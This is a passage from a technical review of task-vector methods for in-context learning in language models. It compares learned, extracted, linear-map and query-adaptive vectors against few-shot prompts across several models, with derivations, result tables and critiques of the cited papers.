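where $x$ is a zero-shot query, $y$ is its correct label, $\mathbb{L}$ is the set of layers and $\mathbb{P}$ the set of token positions that receive a vector. Each combination of layer and position gets its own vector, so two layers and five positions would need ten. In the simplest case there is one vector, added to the last token at one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B that makes 4,096 trained numbers. If a label has several tokens, the loss averages their log-probabilities.

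The following example shows one training step for the query "France Answer:", with the label "Paris" and a vector added at layer 16 of 32.

1. Run the frozen model on the query up to layer 16.
2. Add $\theta$ to the hidden state of the last token, the colon.
3. Run the remaining layers and read off the probability of "Paris". If it is 0.05, the loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69.
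4. Work backwards from the loss to find how it would change if each of the 4,096 entries of the hidden state at layer 16 changed slightly. Since $\theta$ is simply added to that state, the same derivatives apply to $\theta$.
5. Move every entry of $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The model's own weights stay as they were.

A change that only pushes the model towards "Paris" would help on this example and hurt on "Japan Answer:". Over many countries such changes tend to cancel, leaving the changes that help on most queries. These should add the signal for "capital of". They may also add a signal that the answer is a single capitalised word, because anything that makes the correct label more probable lowers the loss.

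For step 5, Yang and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the entries slightly towards zero. They set the learning rate to 0.001 and the weight decay, which controls how strongly the entries shrink, to 0.01.

The amount of labelled data is modest for fine-tuning but large compared with a prompt. For each dataset, the researchers took as many training examples as there were test examples and split them into training and validation sets. Antonyms had 240 pairs for training and 160 for validation. Capitals had only 97 examples to split, and the classification tasks had at most 1,000. Training ran for up to ten rounds of 100 randomly drawn examples, stopping early if validation accuracy didn't improve for two rounds in a row. The researchers kept the vector with the best validation accuracy. By comparison, *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors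 in In-Context Learning* used 32 labelled validation examples to choose layers or heads for extracted vectors.

### Accuracy at every layer

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and seven datasets. Three are word tasks from Todd and colleagues' work: naming a country's capital, a word's first letter in upper case, and a word's antonym. Four are classification tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), question type (TREC), and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and RTE). Each few-shot prompt contained eight demonstrations, chosen at random for each query.

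Yang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer, added each one to the last token, and averaged accuracy over the seven datasets. The learned task vector beat the mean-activation task vector and the function vector at every layer, and at early layers it matched or exceeded the few-shot prompt. Its accuracy declined with depth but stayed well above zero near the end of the model, where the two extracted vectors barely worked.

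A task vector trained for a late layer can improve accuracy without several later layers to act on it, probably because it can push the output directly towards the label words. The need for later layers, inferred from Todd and colleagues' function vector, therefore applies to extracted vectors but not to every vector that improves accuracy.

The learned task vector is ahead of both extracted vectors at every layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap. How the extracted vectors were built may explain some of it. Yang and colleagues took the hidden state from a few-shot prompt with a different query, apparently without averaging over prompts. The state vector experiments showed that such a state can be very noisy. For the function vector, Yang and colleagues summed 100 heads in each model, whereas Brumley and colleagues used 20 on Llama 2 7B. Summing more heads might add activity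 unrelated to the task, although nobody tested this here.

They also compared the learned task vector with the state vector and I2CL on film reviews, using Llama 2 7B. The learned vector did best at every layer, but the researchers restricted all three methods to one layer and the last token. This removes most of what distinguishes I2CL, so the comparison shows that training finds a better single vector but is weak evidence about I2CL as people would use it. Training and evaluation took 58 seconds for the learned task vector, 66 for I2CL and 91 for the state vector, so training by gradient descent need not be slower than extraction.

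### Other positions, more layers and longer prompts

The researchers next started with a vector at the middle layer and the last token, then varied the setting and trained new vectors for each one. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets on Llama 3.1 8B, as reported in the paper's main text.

| Where the vectors are added | Mean-activation task vector | Function vector | Learned task vector |
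|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.80% | 37.30% | 83.49% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.16% | 2.68% | 78.39% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 17.97% | 31.88% | 86.43% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.18% | 6.05% | 82.44% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.15% | 0.38% | 51.39% |
| Last token, layer 16, after eight demonstrations | 56.12% | 74.78% | 84.61% |

The first row is the strongest evidence for Yang and colleagues' view. All three methods add one vector of the same size at the same place, and the trained one scores more than twice as high as the others. It also scores slightly higher than the few-shot prompt (a little under 80%). On these datasets, a single fixed vector can encode the task, but the extracted vectors do it poorly. That counts against the idea that one layer is too few. I2CL may need every layer because its stored averages are individually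 poor, and many small corrections make up for that.

However, the datasets don't include the mappings that should be hardest for one vector. No task mixes a rule with its reverse, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase to lowercase, or uses arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar". Antonyms come closest to a two-way mapping, and an extracted vector already did fairly well on them in Dong and colleagues' tests.

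The fourth-token result is more surprising because the model predicts the answer from the last token, so a vector added elsewhere works only if attention heads in later layers carry its effect there. Training found vectors for which this happens, though they scored five points lower. The four datasets whose prompts contain one or two whole sentences are the real test of this. The three word tasks are easier because their prompts are so short that the fourth token is at or near the end.

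The extracted vectors' scores of 2% to 3% in this row mean little. The researchers copied the hidden state from the same position of a few-shot prompt, and the fourth token of a few-shot prompt lies inside or right next to the first demonstration. The model has processed hardly any evidence of the task by then, so there is little to extract. Copying the last five tokens is also flawed because it overwrites part of the real query with activations from a different query, so the information about which country to look up may be lost.

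### Do more layers help?

Yang and colleagues write that using vectors at several positions or layers improves performance. In their main table, using several positions raised accuracy by three points, but placing a vector at every fourth layer lowered it by one point compared with a single vector, despite using about eight times as many trained values.

The main table probably has two rows swapped, though. It gives 86.43% for vectors at five positions, but an appendix that varies the spacing between layers gives the same figure for a vector at every fourth layer. The paper's results for Llama 2 7B have a similar inconsistency, with 84.60% listed for five positions in one table and for every fourth layer in another. If the rows are swapped, vectors at every fourth layer gained three points and vectors at five positions lost one.

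The appendix still gives little support to the idea that more layers are better.

| Layers that receive a vector (last token only) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Layer 16 only | 83.49% |
| Every eighth layer | 88.50% |
| Every fourth layer | 86.43% |
| Every second layer | 82.40% |

A handful of vectors gave higher accuracy than one, but accuracy then fell as the researchers added more, and with a vector at every second layer it was lower than with a single vector. They describe these results as closely matching and conclude that the spacing doesn't matter. Accuracy dropped six points from the widest spacing to the narrowest, which suggests that spacing does matter, but without repeated runs it is hard to say how much of the drop is chance.

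Combining five positions with every fourth layer clearly hurt accuracy, reducing it to 51.39% on Llama 3.1 8B and to between 45% and 53% on the seven other models. Yang and colleagues traced the loss to the three word tasks and suggest that these tasks are so simple that heavy injection overfits them. The method here trains at least 40 vectors, with more than 160,000 parameters in total, on as few as several dozen capitals.

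Overfitting could explain the drop in accuracy, but the drop is large enough to suggest that training may have failed entirely on the word tasks. If the four classification tasks averaged 90% and the three word tasks scored 0%, the overall average would be 51.4%, almost exactly the reported figure. An overfitted vector would do well on the training words and badly on new ones, but Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training words, so one can't tell whether the vectors overfitted or never began to learn. The stopping rule could have prevented learning, since it ends training after two rounds without improvement, and 40 vectors changing at once may need more than two rounds to find a useful direction.

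The word prompts' short length may also play a part. In "France Answer:", the last five positions cover the whole prompt, including the country's name. Adding vectors to that name from the first layer onwards could obscure which country it is. In a long film review, the vectors would be added only to the last few words.

### With the demonstrations still in the prompt

The vector in the last row of the settings table was trained and tested on eight-shot prompts, with demonstrations drawn from examples not used to train it. Accuracy was 84.61%, about five points above the prompt alone. Both extracted vectors lowered accuracy below that of the prompt alone, which isn't surprising, because they contain at most what the demonstrations already supply.

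With the trained vector, though, the eight demonstrations added only 1.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Either the vector already contains nearly everything the demonstrations would contribute, or more information about the task can't fix the remaining errors. On the other models, the demonstrations still added between 3 and 11 points, so the first explanation can't be true for every model.

Few-shot prompting used eight labelled examples per query, while the vector drew on up to several hundred. The vector's slightly better performance therefore doesn't show that it represents the task better than the model's own in-context learning would with the same labels. Yang and colleagues present the vector as a possible method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and fine-tuning is the more natural comparison for a vector trained this way.

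### An open-ended generation test

The seven datasets all have short answers with one correct label. To test a less constrained task, Yang and colleagues used Myopic, a dataset of questions that offer a small reward now or a larger one later, such as one donut now or two in an hour. The target behaviour is to pick the immediate reward, and the answer is a phrase of several tokens. They used 500 questions for training and 450 for testing.

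The researchers added a trained vector at the middle layer and asked ChatGPT-5 to rate each answer on a ten-point scale, with 10 for choosing the immediate reward and 0 for choosing the later reward or giving an irrelevant answer. They report the ratings only in charts. The learned task vector scored higher than the function vector, the mean-activation vector and the few-shot prompt. The same was true on four smaller Llama models. On the three largest models, they left out the function vector, and the results were largely similar.

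This is useful evidence that training also works when the answer has several tokens, but the task is less open-ended than it sounds, because the question already contains both possible answers and the model only has to pick one and repeat it. Always preferring the immediate reward is also a single tendency that doesn't depend on the query, which is the kind of change a fixed vector suits best. The in-context vector did best on behaviour tasks in Brumley and colleagues' comparison, so it would have been the natural baseline, but Yang and colleagues didn't include it. The ratings also don't measure fluency, although an answer too garbled to show a choice would presumably count as irrelevant.

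### Larger models

The tests on larger models used one trained vector, added to the last token at the middle layer. The table gives averages over the same seven datasets and the recovery fraction calculated from those averages.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot (8) | Learned task vector | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.51% | 81.93% | 78.18% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.52% | 85.44% | 75.59% | 86% |
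| Yi 34B | 14.82% | 81.33% | 81.37% | 100% |

Among these models, the vector matches the few-shot prompt only on Yi 34B and never meaningfully surpasses it. This is a weaker result than the one claimed for Llama 3.1 8B, where the vector was ahead. Adding the vector at the middle layer may be part of the reason, because the smaller model did best with earlier layers and the researchers didn't sweep the layers of the larger models. The appendix gives no accuracies for extracted vectors on these three models, so the evidence that training beats extraction comes only from the models with 3 to 13 billion weights.

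The very low zero-shot accuracy affects how to read the recovery fractions. Llama 3 70B averages 2.51% over seven datasets, so it can't have scored above 18% on film reviews, even if it scored zero on the other six. Random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. The model surely can tell a good review from a bad one, so it must usually have answered with something other than the expected word "positive" or "negative". A vector that only made those two words likely would recover a large part of the few-shot gain.

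Eight demonstrations also show the model which words to use, so the comparison between vector and prompt is still fair. But a high recovery fraction is easier to reach on this benchmark than on the nine classification tasks used to test I2CL, where the zero-shot prompt already did much better. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the models gave a valid label without the vector, which would separate the two effects.

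The other settings gave less predictable results on the larger models. A vector at the fourth token did nearly as well as one at the last token on Llama 3 70B (75.34%), but on Qwen2.5 32B its accuracy fell to 36.04%. Spreading the vectors over five positions or over every fourth layer lowered accuracy on Llama 3 70B by two to three points. On Qwen2.5 32B, one of those two settings raised accuracy from 75.59% to 87.24% and the other left it unchanged. Learned task vectors therefore work at any position on most of the models, but not all.

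The clearest gain came from combining the vector with the prompt. With eight demonstrations and a vector trained alongside them, accuracy was 88.40% on Llama 3 70B, 87.08% on Qwen2.5 32B and 89.69% on Yi 34B. This is 2 to 8 points above the prompt alone and 8 to 11 points above the vector alone. So on large models the demonstrations still provide something that one trained vector at the middle layer doesn't. This could be more information about the task or help that depends on the query, such as a demonstration that resembles it. A fixed vector can't provide help that depends on the query.

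## The case for a shift that depends on the query

Demonstrations might change each query's hidden state differently, pushing the state of an enthusiastic film review towards "positive" and that of a hostile one towards "negative". No single shift can do both, and the average of two opposite shifts may be close to zero. If this is the main reason task vectors fall short, better averaging or better head weights won't be enough, and a method has to compute a new shift for every query.

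### A constant added at the last layer

The argument is easiest to prove at the end of the model. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by an output matrix, which has one row $\mathbf{w}_c$ for every token $c$. The score of token $c$ is $\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{h}$, and the most probable token is the one with the highest score. Adding a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the final state gives

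$$\mathbf{w}_c\cdot(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The second term doesn't contain $\mathbf{h}$, so each label's score moves by the same amount for every query. (Llama models also divide the state by its size before this step, but that scales all the scores alike and leaves their order unchanged.)

With two labels, the model answers "positive" when the margin (the score of "positive" minus the score of "negative") is above zero. A constant vector adds the same number to every margin, so its 4,096 entries only move the cut-off between the two labels. Here are the margins that two imaginary models give to the same four reviews.

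| Review | Correct label | Margin in model 1 | Margin in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | −1 | +2 |
| B | positive | −2 | −3 |
| C | negative | −5 | +1 |
| D | negative | −6 | −4 |

Model 1 answers "negative" every time and gets two reviews right. Adding 3.5 to its margins gives 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5, which makes all four answers correct. Model 2 also gets two right, but review B needs an offset above 3 and review C needs one below −1. No constant corrects both, so the highest possible score is three out of four. Adding a constant at the last layer can therefore correct a general preference for one label, but not an error in how the model ranks the queries.

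### A constant added earlier

The proof works only because every step after the injection is linear. If the vector is injected earlier, the remaining layers process it together with the query, and because those layers aren't linear, the same vector can have different effects on different queries. For example, suppose a unit in a later MLP outputs $\max(0, q + v - 3)$, where $q$ is 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, and $v$ comes from the injected vector. With $v = 0$, the unit outputs 0 for both kinds of review. With $v = 3$, it outputs 2 for positive reviews and still outputs 0 for negative ones.

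A fixed vector can also act through attention. Added at the last token, it can change which tokens later heads attend to, and the information those heads retrieve depends on the query's words. This is how one function vector can produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. Whether a fixed vector is enough therefore depends on how much the later layers can do with it. Yang and colleagues' learned task vectors are consistent with this: they matched or beat the few-shot prompt when added at early layers and lost accuracy when added deeper.

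### Why a prompt has no exact fixed equivalent

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived the change to a model's weights that would reproduce the effect of a prompt exactly. Take an attention layer followed by an MLP. Let $\mathbf{a}(x)$ be the attention output at the query token $x$ without the demonstrations, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ be the amount by which the demonstrations change it. The MLP first multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. For the MLP to behave as if the demonstrations were there, a change $\Delta_x$ to that matrix has to satisfy $\Delta_x\,\mathbf{a}(x) = W\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$. Many matrices do, and the smallest (by the sum of its squared entries) is

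$$\Delta_x = \frac{W\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)\,\mathbf{a}(x)^\top}{\lVert\mathbf{a}(x)\rVert^2}$$

The patch depends on the query through both $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ and $\mathbf{a}(x)$. Because of the residual stream, the block also needs an added vector equal to $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$. Task-vector methods inject the same kind of vector, but here it changes with the query. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched model without the context matched the unpatched model with the context to about $10^{-6}$ at every block.

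Dherin and colleagues take this to suggest that no single fixed update can represent a context exactly. The formula alone doesn't prove it, because it gives the smallest matrix for each query separately, and a larger one might serve many queries at once. A single matrix $M$ would need $M\mathbf{a}(x) = W\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ for every query, so $W\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ would have to be a linear function of $\mathbf{a}(x)$, which is unlikely with softmax attention. In their simplified example without softmax, $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ is linear in the query's own state, so a fixed matrix could be exact as long as $\mathbf{a}(x)$ preserves that state, though a fixed vector still couldn't be.

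Exactness is also a much stricter standard than accuracy, since a classifier only has to score the right label highest. Dherin and colleagues approximated the exact updates for up to 100 queries with a single matrix, fitted by least squares. As the number of queries grew, the error on new queries approached that of the full context. They tested this only on a one-layer transformer doing linear regression, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

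### The linear-map task vector

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* applies a similar least-squares idea to language models with 7 billion or more weights. It fits a matrix that computes a shift from each query's hidden state. The paper calls this shift a "linear task vector", but "linear-map task vector" is a clearer name. The procedure has four steps.

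1. Take 30 labelled demonstrations and 256 further queries without labels.
2. Run the model on each of the 256 queries twice, once with the demonstrations and once without. Record the final hidden state of the last token both times.
3. Put the zero-shot states into the columns of a matrix $H$, and the differences (few-shot state minus zero-shot state) into the columns of $Y$. Find the matrix $W$ that best predicts the differences from the zero-shot states.
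4. For a new query, run the model without demonstrations and add $W\mathbf{h}$ to its final state $\mathbf{h}$.

Step 3 is a ridge regression, which minimises $\lVert Y - WH\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ and has the solution

$$W = YH^\top\left(HH^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

The penalty $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 5, keeps the entries of $W$ small. On Llama 3.1 8B, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, but the 256 queries supply only about a million numbers to predict, so without the penalty infinitely many matrices would fit equally well. Values of 1 and 10 gave the same accuracy as 5. Halving the number of queries to 128 lowered accuracy by half a point, and using only 64 lowered it by three points.

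One can rewrite the solution to see what it does:

$$W\mathbf{h} = \sum_{j=1}^{256} \alpha_j(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad \boldsymbol{\alpha}(\mathbf{h}) = \left(H^\top H + \lambda I\right)^{-1}H^\top\mathbf{h}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the shift that the demonstrations caused on the $j$-th recorded query. The shift for a new query is a weighted sum of the recorded shifts, and the weights depend on how the new state relates to the recorded ones. A hostile review can then get a shift similar to those recorded for other hostile reviews.

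This is enough to fix model 2 in the table above. Suppose its final state has a second entry that tracks sentiment well but has zero weight in the output matrix. The entry is 2 for review A, 3 for B, −3 for C and −2 for D. A matrix that adds twice this entry to the margin gives margins of 6, 3, −5 and −8, so all four answers are correct. The shifts are +4, +6, −6 and −4, which average to zero, so a constant shift estimated by averaging them would leave the margins unchanged.

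The method works only if the zero-shot state already contains the information that the labels depend on. It also relies on labels more than the word "unlabelled" suggests, because the few-shot state contains the model's own answer to each query. The regression therefore trains on 256 answers from the few-shot model, most of them correct. This is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, with the few-shot model as the teacher.

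### Constant, linear and two-layer shifts

To test whether the shift has to depend on the query, the researchers fitted three kinds of mapping to the same differences on Llama 3.1 8B. The constant is the mean difference. The two-layer network has a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) between two matrices and is trained by gradient descent. The table gives average accuracy on eight classification tasks, a set close to the one Li and colleagues used to test I2CL.

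| Shift added to the final hidden state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (zero-shot prompt) | 63.48% |
| Constant | 55.72% |
| Linear map | 75.21% |
| Two-layer network | 77.74% |
| None, with 30 demonstrations in the prompt | 82.66% |

The linear map recovered 61% of the few-shot gain and the two-layer network 74%. A 16-layer network reached 79.36%, but took about 5.5 times as long to fit as the linear map. The researchers conclude that a query-dependent mapping is essential.

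That is convincing for the last layer, and the derivation above predicts it. But the constant did eight points worse than no vector, so it wasn't the best possible constant, because one chosen for accuracy could always be zero. The mean difference minimises the squared error in the hidden state, which can lower accuracy. If demonstrations raise the margin of positive reviews by 10 and lower that of negative ones by 1, the mean shift is +4.5 (with equal numbers of each), and a negative review with a margin of −4 ends up at +0.5 and is misclassified.

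The scoring also left little for a constant shift to improve. The researchers compared only the probabilities of the labels, so preferring a word outside the label set did not lower a model's score. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, much of the gain probably came from making the label words likely, which a constant shift can do even at the last layer.

The better comparison is with a fixed vector injected earlier. On the same model and tasks, Hendel and colleagues' task vector at its best layer scored 70.75%, about five points below the linear map. I2CL, which also adds fixed vectors, beat the linear map on both Llama 2 models once the researchers fitted its scalars to labelled examples, but lost on three newer models. So the 19-point gap between the constant and the linear map mostly reflects where the constant was injected, and a query-dependent shift has a much smaller advantage over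 a well-placed fixed one.

### Transfer from a 72B model to a 7B model

A fitted map can also carry one model's few-shot behaviour into another. The hidden states of a large and a small model have different sizes, so the small model can't use the large model's matrix directly. But models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) assign scores to the same list of tokens, so the map was fitted to predict differences in scores rather than in states. For each of the 256 queries, the input was still the small model's zero-shot state, and the target was the large model's few-shot scores minus the small model's zero-shot scores.

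The experiments used Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 7B with ten demonstrations (14 for the encyclopedia task, which has 14 classes). The table gives averages over the same eight tasks.

| Method | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 58.78% | 69.38% |
| Few-shot prompt | 80.61% | 84.28% |
| Linear map fitted to the model's own few-shot states | 73.57% | 79.96% |
| Linear map fitted to the 72B model's few-shot scores | 80.00% | |

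Transfer raised the 7B model's accuracy by 6.4 points. This matches the 72B model's linear-map accuracy but is four points below its few-shot accuracy, so the researchers' description of the result as matching the 72B model holds only for the linear map. Transfer is also no better than giving the 7B model the ten demonstrations directly, though it takes less compute per query.

The results on single tasks look like distillation. Transfer helped most where the large model was a much better teacher, as in telling subjective from objective sentences, where it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 90.2%. On question types, the large model's few-shot accuracy was lower than the small model's (75.4% against 87.0%), and transfer reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%. The small model's zero-shot states evidently contained most of what it needed to tell subjective from objective sentences, but it lacked a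 good way to extract the answer from them.

### Is a fitted matrix still a task vector?

$W$ might count as a task vector under a literal reading of Hendel and colleagues' definition, since it comes from the demonstrations and the same matrix is used for every query of a task. But it has 4,096 times as many entries as a vector, and the vector that the method adds changes with each query.

A more serious difference is what applies it. A task vector in the middle of a model is interesting because the model's own later layers turn it into the right answer, which suggests that the model uses something like it in ordinary few-shot runs. Nothing comes after the linear map except the output matrix, and the score of token $c$ becomes

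$$\mathbf{w}_c\cdot(\mathbf{h}+W\mathbf{h}) = \left((I+W)^\top\mathbf{w}_c\right)\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

This is what the model would compute if we replaced each row $\mathbf{w}_c$ of the output matrix with $(I+W)^\top\mathbf{w}_c$ and injected nothing. The linear-map task vector is therefore a change to the model's weights, written as an injection. It can reach few-shot accuracy with little compute, but it is weak evidence about how a model represents a task, because a new classifier on top of the zero-shot state would work even if the model had no task representation.

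### One vector as one demonstration

Dong and colleagues' account falls between a constant shift and a full linear map. In their simplified model, if an injected vector acts like one demonstration, the query can change the size of the output but not its direction. With several separate demonstrations, the query can also change the direction.

They also explain why a vector would act this way. They analysed small transformers without softmax, trained on prompts where each input, arrow and output is a separate token. At certain solutions of the training problem, the first layer writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations at each arrow, with the same weights for inputs and outputs. In a zero-shot prompt, the later layers process this sum exactly as they would process one demonstration with a blended input and a blended output. In these small models, the accuracy of the injected vector followed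 a similar pattern to that of a one-demonstration prompt.

Two measurements on full-size language models agree with this. Just before the best injection layer, the last arrow token draws on the outputs of all the demonstrations. When Dong and colleagues altered one demonstration at a time, altering the later ones changed the vector most, as their theory predicts.

The paper's own results on Llama 13B fit less well with the idea, taken literally, that a task vector acts like a single demonstration. Injecting a vector from ten demonstrations into a zero-shot prompt gave 85.2% accuracy on grammatical tasks, compared with 56.2% for a prompt with one real demonstration. On translation, the figures were 73.5% and 57.8%. A blend of ten examples may well define a task more clearly than any one of them. If so, a vector can hold far more information than one demonstration, and the one-demonstration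 limit applies only to the kind of mapping the vector can express.

If one vector is too few, injecting several might help. For a prompt with $N$ real demonstrations, the researchers made $N+1$ vectors, each from its own ten-demonstration prompt, and injected one at every arrow. The table gives accuracy on the two-way mappings (such as swapping the case of a letter), where a single vector did worst.

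| Real demonstrations in the prompt | Prompt alone | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add one to two points, about as much as results vary between runs. Five vectors can in principle express a much richer mapping than one, so one would expect a larger gain if a single demonstration's limit were the main problem. The vectors may be too similar to help, since each blends ten demonstrations of the same task.

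### Several vectors for one output

A shift may also need to change as the model writes its answer. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested task vectors on 3,096 tasks, far more than earlier work. They extracted each vector from a single few-shot prompt, using Hendel and colleagues' method. They built the tasks from instructions in Alpaca, a dataset for training chatbots, and had two Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each task. They gave Llama 3 8B seven demonstrations, and another language model graded its answers from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

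Correctness peaked at layer 15 of 32 for most kinds of task, but for some, such as editing and describing, the layer made little difference. The vectors consistently scored higher on format than on correctness. They worked well for translating a sentence into French or choosing among four topics. They failed on a task that asked for the type of each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark". The few-shot prompt led to the right categories, but the vector only made the model list the items again in different orders.

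Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that such tasks consist of several subtasks. To test this, they asked the model to turn descriptions of cars into short structured records of each car's colour, city and model. On 100 descriptions, they compared injecting nothing, injecting the usual vector at the arrow before the record, and injecting a new vector at each step, taken from the matching position in the last demonstration's record. The table gives the average probability of the correct token.

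| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A vector at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector did no better than using no vector. This is limited evidence against it, because the vector was applied at the arrow, where the model predicts only the opening bracket. But the table shows that the state at the arrow doesn't hold a plan for the whole record that later steps can use.

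The results also count against the query-dependent view. In one example, the state that preceded "green" in the demonstration made the model write "red" for a red car. The vector apparently encoded the instruction to write the colour, and the model took the colour from the query. Each step needed its own vector, but the same vector could work for different cars. This part of the study used one model and one structured task, so it's not clear how far the finding extends.

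The linear map also has difficulty with longer outputs. When the map was fitted to the first output token and its shift was added at every step, Llama 3.1 8B solved 1.6% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 22.3% with no shift. Fitting the map to all output positions raised this to 28.6%, still below the 49.7% reached with the few-shot prompt.

### Generating or retrieving a vector for each query

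The most direct way to make the vector depend on the query is to have another model generate it. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, use a small language model, such as a version of GPT-2. The small model processes the query, and one trained matrix maps its last hidden state to a separate vector for each layer of the large model. The method multiplies these vectors by a strength $\lambda$ and adds them to the last token's hidden states. Gradient descent trains the small model and the matrix together on labelled examples to make the correct answer more probable under the large model, which stays fixed.

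The generator gets no demonstrations as input. It learns the task from its training labels, so it doesn't compress a prompt. It's also large for an add-on. Llama 3 8B needs 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the matrix that produces them from the 768-entry state of the smallest GPT-2 has about 100 million weights, compared with 4,096 for one learned task vector.

ELICIT, a 2025 method by Wang, Yan and colleagues, adapts only partly to the query. As Kang and colleagues describe it, ELICIT keeps a library of task vectors, each associated with a capability, and retrieves the one that suits the input. Two questions that retrieve the same vector get the same shift, so ELICIT can work only if a fixed vector is good enough within each task.

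Kang and colleagues tested adaptive task vectors on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B using ELICIT's datasets and evaluation protocol, with 20 tasks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, safety and language understanding, plus a separate set of unseen tasks. They compared the method with the zero-shot prompt, ELICIT, I2CL, and 16-shot prompts whose demonstrations were either random or retrieved for their similarity to the query. They report higher accuracy on the 20 tasks and strong generalisation to the unseen ones.

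These results support the method more than the theory behind it. The generator learns from labelled training data, but the main comparison doesn't include a fixed vector trained on the same labels. Yang and colleagues found that training alone can more than double a fixed vector's accuracy at the middle layer. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the adaptive method's gain comes from adapting to the query.

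### Fixed vectors that match the prompt

Learned task vectors are the best evidence against this view. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single trained vector, used for every query of a task, did slightly better than the few-shot prompt. This would be impossible if the shift had to come from outside the model separately for each query.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different layers. Demonstrations change the final state differently for each query, as the linear map's advantage over a constant confirms. But a fixed vector added in the middle of the model can cause many of those differences, because the later layers combine it with the query. The claim that no fixed vector can suffice is therefore true at the last layer but false at earlier layers for at least some tasks.

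A weaker version of the case for a query-dependent shift may still hold for harder tasks. Yang and colleagues' datasets contain no mixture of a rule with its reverse and no long structured outputs. The missing experiment is to train a fixed vector at an early layer and a query-dependent one on the same labels, and compare them on two-way mappings. If the fixed vector learned to swap the case of letters, the limit that Dong and colleagues found would come from how the vector was extracted, not from its being fixed.

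## How much few-shot accuracy each method recovers

The results so far come from different models, tasks and scoring rules, and most were reported by the method's own developers. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, which introduced the linear-map task vector, comes closest to a common test. It runs five methods on the same models with the same numbers of demonstrations, so their recovery fractions are directly comparable.

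### Five methods on the same eight tasks

The benchmark uses eight of the nine classification tasks on which Li and colleagues tested I2CL, with the same prompt templates and labels. The ninth, emotion in dialogue, is no longer publicly available. Each prompt has up to 30 demonstrations, with the same number for every label, so a news prompt has seven for each of its four topics. Each accuracy is an average over five random sets of demonstrations.

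On Llama 2 13B, average accuracy was 59.15% with the zero-shot prompt, 82.97% with the few-shot prompt and 79.46% with the linear map. The linear map recovered 20.31 of the 23.82 points between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy, or 85%. The table gives this percentage for each method and model.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
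| Function vector | 3% | 10% | 7% | 4% | 17% | 7% |
| I2CL, scalars not fitted | 18% | 7% | 14% | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| Mean-activation task vector | 40% | 36% | 35% | 43% | 38% | 39% |
| State vector | 44% | 39% | 50% | 46% | 36% | 43% |
| Linear-map task vector | 73% | 61% | 69% | 85% | 62% | 72% |
| Few-shot gain, in points | 26.6 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 23.8 | 19.2 | 20.2 |

The linear map scores highest on every model. Its lead over the next best method is 9.2 points on Llama 2 13B (the figure in the paper's abstract), 2.9 points on Llama 2 7B, and 5.7 points on average. On Llama 2 13B, three tasks (subjectivity, question type and hate speech) account for four fifths of its lead over the state vector. On the other five tasks, it is ahead by about three points.

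This test comes from the paper that introduced the linear map, and some of its design choices may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. Every function vector used ten heads, although Todd and colleagues used more in larger models. Using the same proportion of heads as in GPT-J would give about 36 in Llama 2 13B. The other methods also had only 32 labelled examples for choosing a layer, while the linear map had 256 unlabelled queries.

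The researchers checked the second point on Llama 3.1 8B by giving every method the same 256 queries and giving all but the linear map the labels too. The mean-activation task vector then recovered 46% instead of 38%, the state vector 47% instead of 36%, and the function vector 18% instead of 17%. The linear map still recovered the most, but its lead over the next-best method shrank from 4.7 points to 2.9.

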